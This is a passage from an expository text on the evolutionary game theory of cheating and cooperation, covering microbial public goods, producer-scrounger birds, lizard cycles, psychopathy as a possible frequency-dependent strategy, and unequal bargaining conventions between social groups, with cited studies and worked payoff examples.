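which is the factor by which the ratio of cheats to cooperators has changed. Cheats that grow from 10% to 20% of a culture have a v of 2.25. If v falls from 5 when cheats are rare to 0.5 when they are common, the population settles where v equals 1. If it falls only from 5 to 1.2, cheats still gain most when rare, but they drive the cooperators out.

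### Yeast that share digested sugar

Yeast provides the clearest example of a stable mixture of producers and exploiters. To grow well on sucrose, yeast cells need the enzyme invertase, which splits it into simpler sugars. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) mixed ordinary yeast with a mutant that doesn't make invertase. Producers keep only about 1% of the simpler sugars they make, so the mutant can live off the rest.

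The mutant could invade a population of producers, but producers could also invade a population of mutants under a wide range of conditions. Well-stirred cultures that started with different proportions converged on the same mixture. Neither a slow takeover by one type nor a steady supply of new mutants can produce this result.

Gore and colleagues attribute the mixture to how growth depends on sugar. Extra sugar increases growth a lot when sugar is scarce and very little when it is plentiful. The 1% of its sugar that a producer keeps therefore helps it a lot among mutants but very little among other producers. They also changed the outcome of the competition by making enzyme production reduce growth more, or by adding glucose. This is stronger evidence than fitting a Hawk–Dove ratio to an observed share of aggressive animals, because the experimenters changed the payoffs and the outcome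 changed as the model predicted.

*The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports that about a tenth of wild yeast strains don't secrete invertase. That fits a stable mixture of secretors and non-secretors, but a single survey can't rule out mutation or migration as the source of the non-secretors.

It is less clear whether producers are worse off when non-producers are present. In the experiments Meadows describes, a mixture of the two produced the most yeast. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) traces this to how yeast uses sugar. Cells waste more sugar when it is abundant, so a population of only producers can release more than it uses efficiently. In the simple snowdrift game, by contrast, everyone does worse at the equilibrium than in a population of only cooperators.

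### Bacteria that share iron-binding molecules

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules called siderophores, which bind iron in a form that cells can absorb. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can take them up, so a mutant that makes none can use its neighbours'. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, tested three pairs of producers and non-producers. Researchers had created the first non-producer with ultraviolet light and the second by deleting a gene. The third had arisen spontaneously during 19 daily transfers in the laboratory. Using three pairs made it less likely that the result was a side effect of one mutation.

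For each pair, they mixed cheats and cooperators in ratios from 1:1,000 to 100:1, grew them for a day in shaken, iron-poor vials, and counted colonies of each type. In all three pairs, cheats did better the rarer they were at the start. Vials that started with mostly cheats ended with about a tenth as many bacteria as vials that started with very few cheats.

But common cheats did worse than cooperators only in the first pair. In the other two, cheats were at least as fit as cooperators even at a ratio of 100:1, so Ross-Gillespie and colleagues expected them to take over eventually unless groups competed. The first pair's cheat descended from a strain that couldn't make one amino acid, so it may have had handicaps unrelated to iron.

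A simple model in the same paper explains how cheats can gain most when rare and still win. Suppose cooperators grow at rate 1, cheats grow at rate 1 + b, and growth continues for a time T. Then

v = e^(bT).

More cooperators mean more usable iron and a longer period of growth, which gives cheats more time to outgrow cooperators. With b = 0.5, v is about 7.4 if growth lasts 4 time units, as it might when cheats are rare, and about 1.6 if it lasts only 1. Because v never falls below 1, this mechanism can slow cheats down but can't stop them. When Ross-Gillespie and colleagues sampled cultures of the first pair after 6 hours instead of 24, the effect of frequency was not statistically detectable, as the model predicts.

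To get a stable mixture, cooperators must receive more of the benefit than cheats do. In one version of their second model, making siderophores halves a cell's growth, and growth is proportional to the siderophores available. If r measures how much of its supply a cell gets from itself and its relatives, and p is the share of cheats, then

v = 2(1 − r)(1 − p) / [r + (1 − r)(1 − p)].

When r is zero, v is always 2 and cheats take over. When r is 0.2, v is 1.6 for rare cheats, falls to 1 when they make up 75% of the population, and drops below 1 above that share. The experimenters shook the vials to try to keep r close to zero.

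Ross-Gillespie and colleagues counted 12 studies, in seven microbial species, in which cheats did better when rarer. They point out that most of these studies didn't test why. The count is therefore good evidence that frequency matters, but the 12 cases aren't necessarily stable mixtures of cheats and cooperators.

### When making nothing pays

A strain that makes no siderophores exploits its neighbours only if it gains from their production and they lose by it. Morgan and colleagues tested both conditions in a related species, *P. fluorescens*, over about six generations. Non-producers were fitter alongside producers than on their own, whether they started as half of the population or as one cell in 10,000. In the half-and-half mixture, producers were less fit than on their own.

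The same thing can happen inside an animal. In *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, Harrison, Browning and colleagues (2006) infected waxmoth larvae with producers, non-producers or both. Non-producers grew faster in mixed infections than alone, while producers grew more slowly. Larvae infected only with producers died after 12 hours on average, two hours sooner than those infected only with non-producers.

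The advantage depends on which other nutrients are scarce. Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, found that *P. aeruginosa* cheats spread to high frequency when carbon was scarce but not when phosphorus was. Siderophores contain carbon, so making them slows growth only if the cell could have used that carbon to grow. In another bacterium, *Burkholderia cenocepacia*, Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019) found that mutants unable to make the main siderophore couldn't exploit the siderophore made by other cells, because the genes for making it and for taking it up work together.

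Natural populations contain both cheating and resistance to it. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues found non-producers and low producers in many soil and pond communities of *Pseudomonas* (*Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, 2017). Non-producers had genes for several receptors, which let them use several kinds of siderophore. Different producers made different siderophores, so a non-producer without the matching receptor couldn't exploit them. This looks more like a continuing arms race than a stable ratio of two types.

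In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, cheats sometimes replace cooperators completely. Andersen, Marvig and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term social dynamics drive loss of function in pathogenic bacteria*, found that *P. aeruginosa* often stopped making siderophores during long infections but kept the receptor for taking them up. The bacteria lost the receptor only after the producers had disappeared. This order suggests that the non-producers had been using their neighbours' siderophores. It also means that exploitation ended when there were no producers left to exploit, as it does in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

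### Cheats that destroy the population

Cheats can also spread so successfully that the whole population collapses. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, tens of thousands of cells gather into a fruiting body. A few become hardy spores, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, such cheats have repeatedly spread quickly in laboratory experiments, and some caused large population crashes or even extinction.

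The outcome varies with the cheat. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put mixtures of normal *Myxococcus* and different cheats through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted at high frequency without much effect on the total population, while others persisted after a major crash. Some died out while the normal strain survived, and others caused the entire population to die out.

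An equation that tracks only each type's share of the population can't predict such an extinction. The cheats' share may keep rising until the round in which too few spores form for the population to survive. Exploiters that outcompete cooperators even when common can therefore still die out if they need cooperators to get through the next famine.

However, a population can recover from a crash. In *Evolution of an obligate social cheater to a superior cooperator*, Fiegna, Yu and colleagues (2006) described a cheat whose descendants regained the ability to form spores through a single mutation. The new strain outcompeted both its cheating ancestor and the original cooperator, and the old cheat couldn't exploit it.

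A mixture of cooperators and cheats that resists invasion by a rare mutant can still die out when conditions suddenly worsen. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* describes an experiment by Alvaro Sanchez and Jeff Gore in which yeast populations with and without cheats were both stable under constant conditions. When the researchers suddenly diluted them into a harsh environment, all the cooperator-only populations survived, but only one of six mixed populations did. Six mixed populations are too few to give an exact survival rate, but the contrast is large.

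### Why some populations settle and others cycle

The experiments so far ended in coexistence, takeover or collapse, but in some systems cheats rise and fall repeatedly. Liu, Wild and West (2023), in *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics*, built a model to find out what makes the difference. Cooperators (C) and cheats (D) both grow until their combined number reaches the environment's capacity, K:

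dC/dt = rC[1 − (C + D)/K]

dD/dt = h·A·B·rD[1 − (C + D)/K].

Here h is the basic benefit of cheating. The factor A rises with the number of cooperators in a given volume, because cheats in a crowded culture are close to cooperators. The factor B rises with cooperators' share of the population, because each cheat has more cooperators to exploit when cheats are few. Either effect can be turned off in the model.

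If nothing disturbs the population, both types stop growing when it reaches capacity, and their proportions then stay constant. This equilibrium is weaker than the one in Gore's yeast because these equations would not restore the proportions after a change.

Liu and colleagues then diluted the simulated populations at regular intervals, as experimenters do when they move a little of a culture to fresh medium. If cheats depended only on the cooperators' share, the population settled at the mixture where both types grew equally fast. Dilution didn't disturb this balance because it makes both types scarcer without changing their proportions.

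When cheats depended on the cooperators' density, dilution made the population cycle. Suppose h is 2 and A rises from 0 to 1 as cooperators become denser, passing 1/2 at some threshold. Cheats then outgrow cooperators only above that threshold. Just after a dilution, cooperators are too sparse to be exploited, so their share grows. As the culture fills up, cheats overtake them, until the next dilution restarts the cycle. Unlike the cycles in simulated repeated games, these need no neutral drift or third strategy.

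When Liu and colleagues divided the population into many small groups that mixed only partly, chance produced a slower cycle, in which the share of cheats rose and fell roughly every 10 to 20 rounds of growth. These swings faded when there were more groups.

The cycles in the model resemble several that researchers have observed. Cheats rise and fall in laboratory populations of self-copying RNA molecules, where some molecules rely on others for the copying enzyme. They also rise and fall in cultured viruses, where defective copies depend on intact ones. This is so common that virologists have named it the von Magnus effect. In nature, cheats oscillate in the insect pathogen *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and Liu and colleagues suggest that winter acts as the yearly dilution.

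Regular dilution didn't cause cycles in several experiments with bacteria and viruses. Liu and colleagues think density may matter less in well-stirred liquids. This would be easy to test by changing the dilution or the amount of food. So far, they have only matched the model to results that were already published, without measuring how strongly density affected cheats in each system.

Direct evidence shows that population density can affect how well cheats do. In *Density Dependence and Cooperation*, Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues found theoretically that higher densities are relatively bad for cooperation when cells share what they produce. A more recent experiment, *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, used a yeast that forms fast-sinking, snowflake-shaped clusters. Single cells can attach to a cluster and sink with it without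 helping to build it. They did this often at high density and became relatively fitter, but at low density they seldom met a cluster and had trouble persisting, even though they grew faster than the cluster-forming cells. A ratio of cheats to cooperators that is stable in one culture may therefore be unstable in a more dilute one.

### Traces of conflict in amoeba genomes

Biologists have looked for genetic traces of long coexistence in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which lives as single cells until it starves. Thousands of cells then form a fruiting body, in which about a fifth die to build a stalk and the rest become spores. A strain cheats if it contributes less than its share to the stalk and more to the spores.

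Ostrowski, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Genomic Signatures of Cooperation and Conflict in the Social Amoeba*, sequenced 20 wild strains. They looked at about 140 genes, any one of which, when disabled in an earlier experiment, had turned a cooperator into a cheat. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Do cheaters have an evolutionary advantage?*, the team had expected to find an arms race, which would have left little variation around these genes.

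Instead, they found more variation in these genes than in others. Populations in Texas and Virginia were also more alike at these genes than at others, as expected if selection kept the same variants in both places. The genes hadn't diverged unusually fast from those of a sister species. Ostrowski and colleagues concluded that neither cheating nor cooperation had been able to take over.

Some of the evidence suggested otherwise. Selection that preserves several variants of a gene should keep many of them at intermediate frequencies, but the variant frequencies in genes linked to cheating were unusually skewed. Two genes also showed strong signs that new variants had repeatedly replaced old ones, which might reflect arms races. And disabling a gene can cause cheating even if none of its natural variants do.

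Later work has made a stalemate less certain. De Oliveira and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, analysed 67 strains and attributed the extra variation to weak selection. Amoebae spend many generations as single cells, during which selection can't act on genes they use only in groups, so slightly harmful mutations accumulate. Ostrowski and colleagues had rejected this explanation, partly because the genes they studied were active as often and as strongly as others in a laboratory strain, but laboratory activity doesn't show how often wild amoebae form groups. A third study, described in *Arms races and cooperation among amoebae in the wild* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2018), found signs of arms races in a different set of genes. The genomes show that these genes have an unusual evolutionary history, but they don't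 yet establish that cheats persist because they do well when rare.

Experiments with living amoebae also show that success isn't always due to cheating. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains and followed 12 populations under each of two treatments for ten rounds of fruiting. When cells mostly grouped with relatives, one strain won in all 12 populations. When they grouped with strangers, the same three strains predominated in all 12. Exploitation during fruiting didn't explain which strains won, even though grouping with strangers seemed to give cheats an opportunity. Where amoebae do cheat, they may damage the stalks they depend on. A 2024 study of *Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that shortened stalks may limit the success of obligate cheaters even when there are plenty of partners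 to exploit.

### Birds that eat what others find

Ecologists have tested the same logic in animals with the producer–scrounger game. In a feeding flock, a bird can look for food itself (produce) or watch for others' discoveries and join them (scrounge). Suppose a flock has G birds and each find contains F seeds. The finder eats a of them before anyone else arrives, and then shares the rest equally with all the scroungers. If n birds scrounge, then for every find each producer makes, the two types get:

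Producer: a + (F − a)/(n + 1)

Scrounger: (G − n)(F − a)/(n + 1)

Setting these equal gives the stable share of scroungers,

n/G = 1 − a/F − 1/G.

Suppose each producer in a flock of six birds finds 12 seeds, eats 4 at once, and shares the rest equally with any scroungers. A single scrounger gets 20 seeds, while each producer gets 8. If five birds scrounge, each gets 1.3 seeds and the one producer gets 5.3. With three of each, every bird gets 6. All six would get 12 if nobody scrounged, but the first bird to start scrounging would then do better than the rest.

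Mottley and Giraldeau (2000), in *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria*, tested this with captive spice finches. A bird could release seeds on one side of the cage but could only eat seeds released by others on the other side, so it could not produce and scrounge at the same time. They first showed that scroungers got more seeds than producers when few birds scrounged and fewer when many did. When the birds could choose sides freely, flocks moved towards the predicted share of scroungers over several days.

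This is the most complete test of the prediction in animals, because the experimenters measured payoffs on both sides of the balance and then watched the flocks approach it. But they measured seeds eaten, not offspring. The birds also changed their behaviour from day to day, so the experiment shows that individuals can reach such a mixture by learning, not that selection maintains a hereditary class of scroungers. And although scroungers take advantage of the finders' work, the finders are feeding themselves, not making a sacrifice to help others.

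### Lizards that never settle

Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three inherited types, marked by throat colour. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males hold no territory, resemble females and sneak matings. Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, followed a wild population for six years. Orange males could take females from blue males, yellow males could sneak past orange males, and blue males could keep yellow males away.

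Each type could therefore spread when rare among the type it beats, so none was an ESS. Sinervo and Lively's model, which used payoffs estimated in the field, predicted that the three types would take turns being common, and they did. The six years of data covered only about one full cycle, so they support the predicted order more strongly than they show that the cycle repeats.

The lizards show that a natural population can keep several strategies without settling into a fixed mixture. They are a less direct test of exploitation, because although a yellow male profits from the territory an orange male defends, the orange male doesn't defend it for anyone else's benefit. The closest thing to cooperation is among blue males. *Self-recognition, color signals, and cycles of greenbeard mutualism and altruism* (Sinervo et al., 2006) reported that unrelated blue males settle next to each other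 and cooperate. When orange males are nearby, one partner may bear most of the burden of keeping them away from the other.

### Are uncooperative animals cheating at all?

A bird that brings little food to a shared nest may be young, weak or hungry rather than an exploiter. In *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies*, Riehl and Frederickson (2016) reviewed the evidence from cooperatively breeding vertebrates and social insects. They argue that an animal is a cheat only if it has more offspring than cooperators do and reduces its partners' success. Uncooperative individuals usually had fewer offspring than cooperators.

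If that is right, the persistence of exploitation by many such animals doesn't need an evolutionary explanation. Like the young and sick animals that behave like Mouse in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, they appear in every generation even though selection doesn't favour their behaviour. However, in their review, Riehl and Frederickson did find a role for frequency dependence. In the cases where cheating did seem to benefit the cheater, its declining success as it became common often limited it, more than punishment did.

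Partnerships between species have the same problem. Jones, Afkhami and colleagues, in *Cheaters must prosper*, also define cheating by its effects on fitness. Their review of several well-studied partnerships found many low-quality partners, but very little evidence that any of them gained by contributing less. A plant's root bacteria, for example, may supply little nitrogen because they are bad at fixing it.

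Evidence that exploiters benefit may still not be enough to support the theory. Pine sawfly larvae defend themselves in groups, and TheScienceBreaker reports a study in which males were more likely than females to leave the defence to others. These males grew faster than males that joined in. But growth is only part of reproductive success, and the two groups of males might differ in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show whether freeloading would still be an advantage if most males did it.

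The best-documented cheat in an animal society is probably a lineage of the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*. Its ordinary workers work and lay eggs without mating. The cheats, which are genetically distinct from the workers, lay more eggs and do almost no work. In *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies*, Dobata and Tsuji (2013) put cheats and workers together in laboratory colonies, and the cheats survived better and left more offspring. But a colony made up only of cheats produced no offspring.

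That is a true exploiter's advantage, measured in survival and reproduction. But unlike Hawks, which lose to Doves once Hawks become too common, the cheats didn't lose to workers in the mixed colonies. They fail only when the workers are gone, so the lineage can last only if it reaches new colonies before it ruins the old ones.

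## Are exploitative people a stable minority, or is inequality a stable convention?

In at least one ant species, a distinct hereditary lineage lives off the work of others. Some psychologists think a small part of the human population does much the same, and that selection keeps it small. A rival explanation is that exploiters need not differ from their victims. They may just hold the better position under a convention that nobody gains by abandoning alone.

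### Psychopathy as a strategy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, a lack of remorse, deceit and chronic antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually score it on a checklist of 20 traits, and the common threshold for a diagnosis is 30 points out of 40. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) cites estimates that 1–3% of the general population and 20–30% of prisoners have psychopathy.

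In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, Mealey (1995) argued that sociopathy persists because of the role emotions play in cooperation. Guilt and affection keep people cooperating even when defecting would benefit them more in the short run. Other people can see these emotions and use them to choose trustworthy partners, so anyone who can fake them can win trust and then cheat. Mealey expected selection to keep such cheats rare, because potential victims become better at spotting them.

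Mealey described social life as a prisoner's dilemma, in which defectors do better than cooperators however common defectors are, so the game alone can't keep them rare, but growing vigilance could. Suppose a successful deception earns 2 points more than honest dealing, while a failed one earns 6 points less. Cheating then does better than honesty on average as long as fewer than a quarter of attempts fail. If people become more watchful as cheats become more common, and foil a quarter of attempts when cheats make up 2% of the population, the share of cheats settles at 2%.

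Mealey distinguished two kinds of sociopath, a term she also used for psychopaths. Primary sociopaths inherit a temperament that leaves them almost without social emotions, and they cheat in most situations throughout their lives. She predicted that they would make up a small, unchanging share of every culture and come from all social classes. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker predisposition and turn to cheating in response to circumstances such as a disrupted childhood or poor prospects. Their numbers should rise and fall with social conditions, which change too fast for gene frequencies to follow.

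An unchanging share is an odd prediction for a theory of frequency dependence, because the equilibrium share depends on the penalty for failure. If a failed deception lost the cheat 18 points instead of 6, cheating would stop being worthwhile once a tenth of attempts failed. With detection proportional to the number of cheats, their equilibrium share would be 0.8% instead of 2%. A constant share therefore makes sense only if it reflects average conditions over a long evolutionary past. Ene and colleagues report that researchers have yet to establish whether rates of psychopathy differ between cultures, and that nobody has assessed it in small-scale societies. They expect it to be a handicap among hunter-gatherers, who depend on sharing food and ostracise people who don't cooperate.

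### What would count as evidence

Selection can maintain psychopathy as a strategy only if it is heritable. In twin and family studies, genes account for 40–60% of the variation in psychopathic traits. Ene and colleagues describe an adoption study of 561 families that separated inheritance from upbringing. Antisocial behaviour in the biological mother predicted callous, unemotional traits in her child at 27 months, although the two had no contact. Positive reinforcement by the adoptive mother reduced the risk.

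But most human personality traits are heritable, whatever keeps them in the population. Psychopathic traits also vary continuously, and the diagnostic threshold doesn't mark off a separate class of people. They are therefore only loosely comparable to genetically distinct animal types, such as the throat-colour types of side-blotched lizards.

Reproductive success is more informative. In a stable mixture, exploiters and their victims reproduce equally well. Researchers often treat a larger number of children as evidence that psychopathy is adaptive. But if psychopathic people consistently left more descendants than others, their share of the population would be growing, and something else would have to explain why they are still a small minority.

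### Do psychopathic people have more children?

Results so far conflict on whether psychopathy increases reproductive success. *Psychopathic men have more children, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes a community study in which psychopathy was associated with having more children among men but not women. Međedović (2025) studied offenders in *Reproductive ecology of dark personalities*. *New psychology research reveals differences in fertility outcomes* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that psychopathy reduced reproductive success in that study through criminal behaviour.

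*Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (2025) studied 690 Croatians chosen to represent the general population. Psychopathy had no significant correlation with the number of children. It predicted more children only in a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, including sadism. Sadism was correlated with psychopathy (0.61) and associated with fewer children. So among equally sadistic people, the more psychopathic had more children, but psychopathic people overall did not clearly have more than others. The youngest participants were 21, so many had not finished having children.

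Reproductive success depends on whether children survive and reproduce as well as on how many are born, but few studies measure this. Ene and colleagues found studies linking psychopathic traits, especially recklessness and antisocial behaviour, to earlier death and to worse health or survival among offspring.

If selection shaped psychopathy for exploiting others, psychopaths should tend to spare their kin, because harming relatives reduces the spread of one's own genes. Ene and colleagues tested this in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, using the files of 289 violent men. They reported that men with higher psychopathy scores had less closely related victims. That fits the theory, but it would also happen if psychopathic men got into more conflicts with strangers.

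### What the genetic studies add

A genetic correlation measures how much the genetic influences on two traits overlap, on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Exploring the genetic correlations of antisocial behaviour and life history traits*, Tielbeek, Barnes and colleagues (2018) combined data on 31,968 people. They found that DNA variants associated with antisocial behaviour tended to go with having more children (a genetic correlation of 0.50) and having a first child at a younger age (−0.64 with age at first birth). They called this preliminary, partly because the variants they measured explained only 2.9% of the differences in antisocial behaviour.

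*Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues, 2022), a larger study of 85,359 people, again found a strong correlation with early parenthood (−0.58). *A polygenic score for age‐at‐first‐birth predicts disinhibition* found that in two long-running studies, one British and one from New Zealand, people whose genes predicted early parenthood were somewhat more likely to have a criminal record.

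Education may account for some of this. The 2022 study also found a genetic correlation of −0.46 between antisocial behaviour and years of schooling. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) used data on 409,629 British people and found that genetic variants predicting more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. Carriers of variants linked to antisocial behaviour could therefore have more children because they leave school earlier, not because they gain from exploiting others. The studies also used broad measures that included aggression and childhood conduct problems, so they provide little evidence about psychopathy.

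Nobody has yet measured frequency dependence in psychopathy. These studies all record how people fare at the existing frequency of psychopathic traits. A test would compare how well psychopathic people do across many populations in which the traits are rarer or more common, as microbiologists do with mixed cultures. It would also need data on victims, and Ene and colleagues note that researchers know little about how often psychopathic people's manipulation works.

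### The case for harmful mutations

The main alternative treats psychopathy as a by-product of mutations that selection has not yet removed. *The evolution of personality disorders* says each person has about 70 new mutations, many with effects too mild for selection to remove them quickly. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* adds that some mildly harmful variants can become common by chance.

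A harmful gene variant settles at a frequency roughly equal to its mutation rate divided by the reproductive disadvantage it causes. If mutations in 1,000 genes can each raise the risk slightly, and each mutation arises in one gene copy per 100,000 and reduces reproduction by 0.1%, each variant settles at about 1%. Since everyone has two copies of nearly every gene, the average person would carry about 20 such variants. Some people would carry 10 and others 30 by chance, which would produce a continuum of traits with a small extreme group at one end.

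This explanation fits the continuous distribution of psychopathic traits better than two distinct types do. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a people in Paraguay, cites other evidence for it, namely that rare variants seem to explain most genetic effects on personality and that inbreeding is associated with less socially desirable traits. In the 2022 antisocial-behaviour study, common variants explained 7.7% of the variation, while family studies put heritability at about 50%. Rare mutations could account for part of the difference, although combining different measures from 28 samples probably lowered the 7.7% figure.

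The mutation account predicts that psychopathic people leave fewer descendants, which fertility studies don't consistently show. Still, it explains why psychopathy is heritable and rare without assuming any advantage from exploiting others. Crusio (1995) had already objected in *The sociopathy of sociobiology* that Mealey's reasoning was flawed and that she read too much into the genetic evidence. The commentary *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004) argued that at least one other hypothesis explained her data equally well.

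A third possibility is that frequency dependence applies to acts rather than people. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* uses prisoner's dilemma experiments to argue that a generally cooperative population has a minority of psychopathic actions rather than a minority of psychopaths. In the Hawk–Dove game, too, the same overall rate of aggression can come from a few individuals who always play Hawk or from everyone playing Hawk occasionally.

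### An arbitrary rule can settle a conflict

The explanation of exploitation as a convention starts with a different problem, the waste in contests between rivals. In Maynard Smith's contests of pure display, two rivals try to outlast each other and together use up, on average, the whole value of the prize, v. Rational players could avoid this waste by tossing a coin, and Maynard Smith asked whether selection could produce something equivalent.

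Suppose each contest has two labels, such as "first to arrive" and "second to arrive", and each animal has each label half the time. Residents will persist until they have lost M in fitness if they arrive first, where M is greater than v, and retreat at once if they arrive second. Against each other they lose no fitness and win half their contests, so they average v/2. A mutant that ignores the label and always persists until it has lost m, where m is less than M, still wins when it arrives first. When it arrives second, it loses the contest and m in fitness, so it averages v/2 − m/2. A mutant that outlasts the residents wins every contest but loses M in fitness in half of them, so it averages v − M/2, which is also less than v/2 because M is greater than v.

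The opposite rule would work just as well, and whichever becomes established first persists. Maynard Smith's example was an experiment with hamadryas baboons, in which a male who had watched another male form a bond with a female did not challenge him for her. When the experimenter reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the male who had held back kept her.

The baboons took turns, so neither always lost. Human conventions often depend on labels that people keep for life, such as sex, caste or ethnicity. The same kind of convention that gives each animal half the prizes can then give one group most of them.

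### Why roles rule out mixtures

*A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten 1978, circulated that year and published in 1980) proves that if two opponents always have different roles and know which is which, a strategy can be an ESS only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. In each role, any other action must do worse against residents, which makes role-based conventions quite unlike a Hawk–Dove mixture.

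Geritz (2011) gives a short proof. Suppose residents play x in role 1 and y in role 2, and some other action, z, does exactly as well as y against x. Consider a mutant that plays x in role 1 and z in role 2. It ties with residents when it meets residents, so the resident strategy can be an ESS only if it does better than the mutant against mutants. Write π₁ and π₂ for the payoffs in the two roles. Adding up both roles, the two strategies earn the following against a mutant:

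Resident: π₁(x,z) + π₂(x,y)

Mutant: π₁(x,z) + π₂(x,z)

Since y and z do equally well against x, these totals are equal, and the resident strategy fails the second ESS condition.

The Hawk–Dove mixture is stable because overly aggressive mutants meet each other. When contestants have separate roles, an animal that becomes more aggressive as an intruder meets only owners, so selection doesn't remove the change. The actions in a mixed strategy must earn equal payoffs, so a mixed strategy can't be an ESS in contests with separate roles. By contrast, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that an ESS is likely to be mixed when opponents have no distinguishing role.

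Selten's condition also exposes a weakness in the display example. Maynard Smith compared his rule only with strategies that ignore the label. A mutant that follows the rule but would give up sooner if challenged does as well as the residents, because nobody challenges it. Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that such rules are stable only if the fight that would follow a challenge is damaging enough. Since such fights are rare, readiness to fight could decay by drift, much as tit-for-tat players can lose their readiness to retaliate.

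Where roles don't affect the payoffs, *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that the stable outcomes match a type of correlated equilibrium, a solution concept from economics. In a correlated equilibrium, each player follows a signal from outside the game, and neither gains by deviating from it. Arriving first and belonging to a visible group are both such signals.

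### A bargain between two groups

A small bargaining game shows how this can produce lasting exploitation. Two people divide 100 points. Each demands 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. The payoff to the player choosing the row is:

| | Partner demands 30 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 70 |
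|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Demand 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Demand 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

If the population is divided into Blues and Greens, who differ only in colour, one possible convention is that the Blue demands 70 and the Green demands 30 whenever the two meet. A player of either colour who alone asked for less would get less, and one who alone asked for more would get nothing, so the convention is a strict equilibrium and meets Selten's condition. The reverse convention and an equal split also meet it.

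If demanding no more than half counts as cooperation, this is exploitation. The Blue profits from the Green's restraint, and the Green gets 30 instead of the 50 each would get from an equal split. Yet there is no exploitative type of person here, since a Blue child raised as a Green would learn to demand 30, and Blues may divide everything equally among themselves.

Without colours, the same game has a stable mixture in which 4/7 of the population demands 70 and the rest demand 30. Everyone averages 30, because about a third of all meetings pair two people who demand 70, and both get nothing. Exploiters in this mixture do no better than their victims, since people would switch strategies if they did. Under the colour convention, Greens can't become Blue, so the gap between 70 and 30 lasts. The convention also wastes less than the mixture, because no bargain fails.

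Greens can end the unequal convention by acting collectively, because Blues do better by demanding 50 once more than 2/7 of Greens (about 29%) insist on 50. Until then, every Green who demands 50 gets nothing from most Blues. An equal split is harder to overturn by this measure, because more than 40% of Blues would have to demand 70 before Greens started accepting 30.

### How unequal conventions arise

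Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated this game in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001). Their agents remembered what recent partners had demanded and usually chose the best response to it, but occasionally demanded something at random. When the agents had arbitrary coloured tags, they sometimes developed classes, with agents of one colour regularly demanding more from agents of the other.

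In the very long run, random deviations favoured equal division, as expected from the thresholds of 29% and 40%. But an unequal convention could last an extremely long time first, because many agents had to deviate in quick succession to end it. It lasted longer when agents had longer memories. An unequal convention can therefore outlast a society that adopts it, even if the convention is unstable in theory.

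The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), extended such models to groups of unequal size. If a population is 10% Green and 90% Blue and mixes at random, each Green meets Blues nine times as often as each Blue meets Greens. Greens therefore learn how to deal with Blues faster than Blues learn how to deal with Greens. This can put Greens at a disadvantage. O'Connor calls this the cultural Red King effect, by analogy with the Red King effect in biology, which favours slowly evolving species.

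Whether fast learning hurts depends on what people learn first. Suppose the possible demands are 40, 50 and 60, and everyone starts by choosing among them at random. Demanding 40 then earns an average of 40, demanding 50 earns about 33, and demanding 60 earns 20. Greens soon learn to demand 40, and Blues, who learn later, find they can get 60. If the options are 30, 50 and 70, demanding 50 does best at the start, and quick learners are more likely to end up with an equal split.

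Laboratory groups form conventions of this kind. Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis (2002) randomly gave people red or blue labels and had them play a Hawk–Dove game repeatedly with changing partners. Players of one colour tended to become the aggressive ones. When the game also offered a cooperative option, players of the disadvantaged colour tended to cooperate with each other. Aydin Mohseni, O'Connor and Hannah Rubin later tested the Red King effect by having 112 people in 14 groups play a bargaining game. Minority members ended up with less than majority members.

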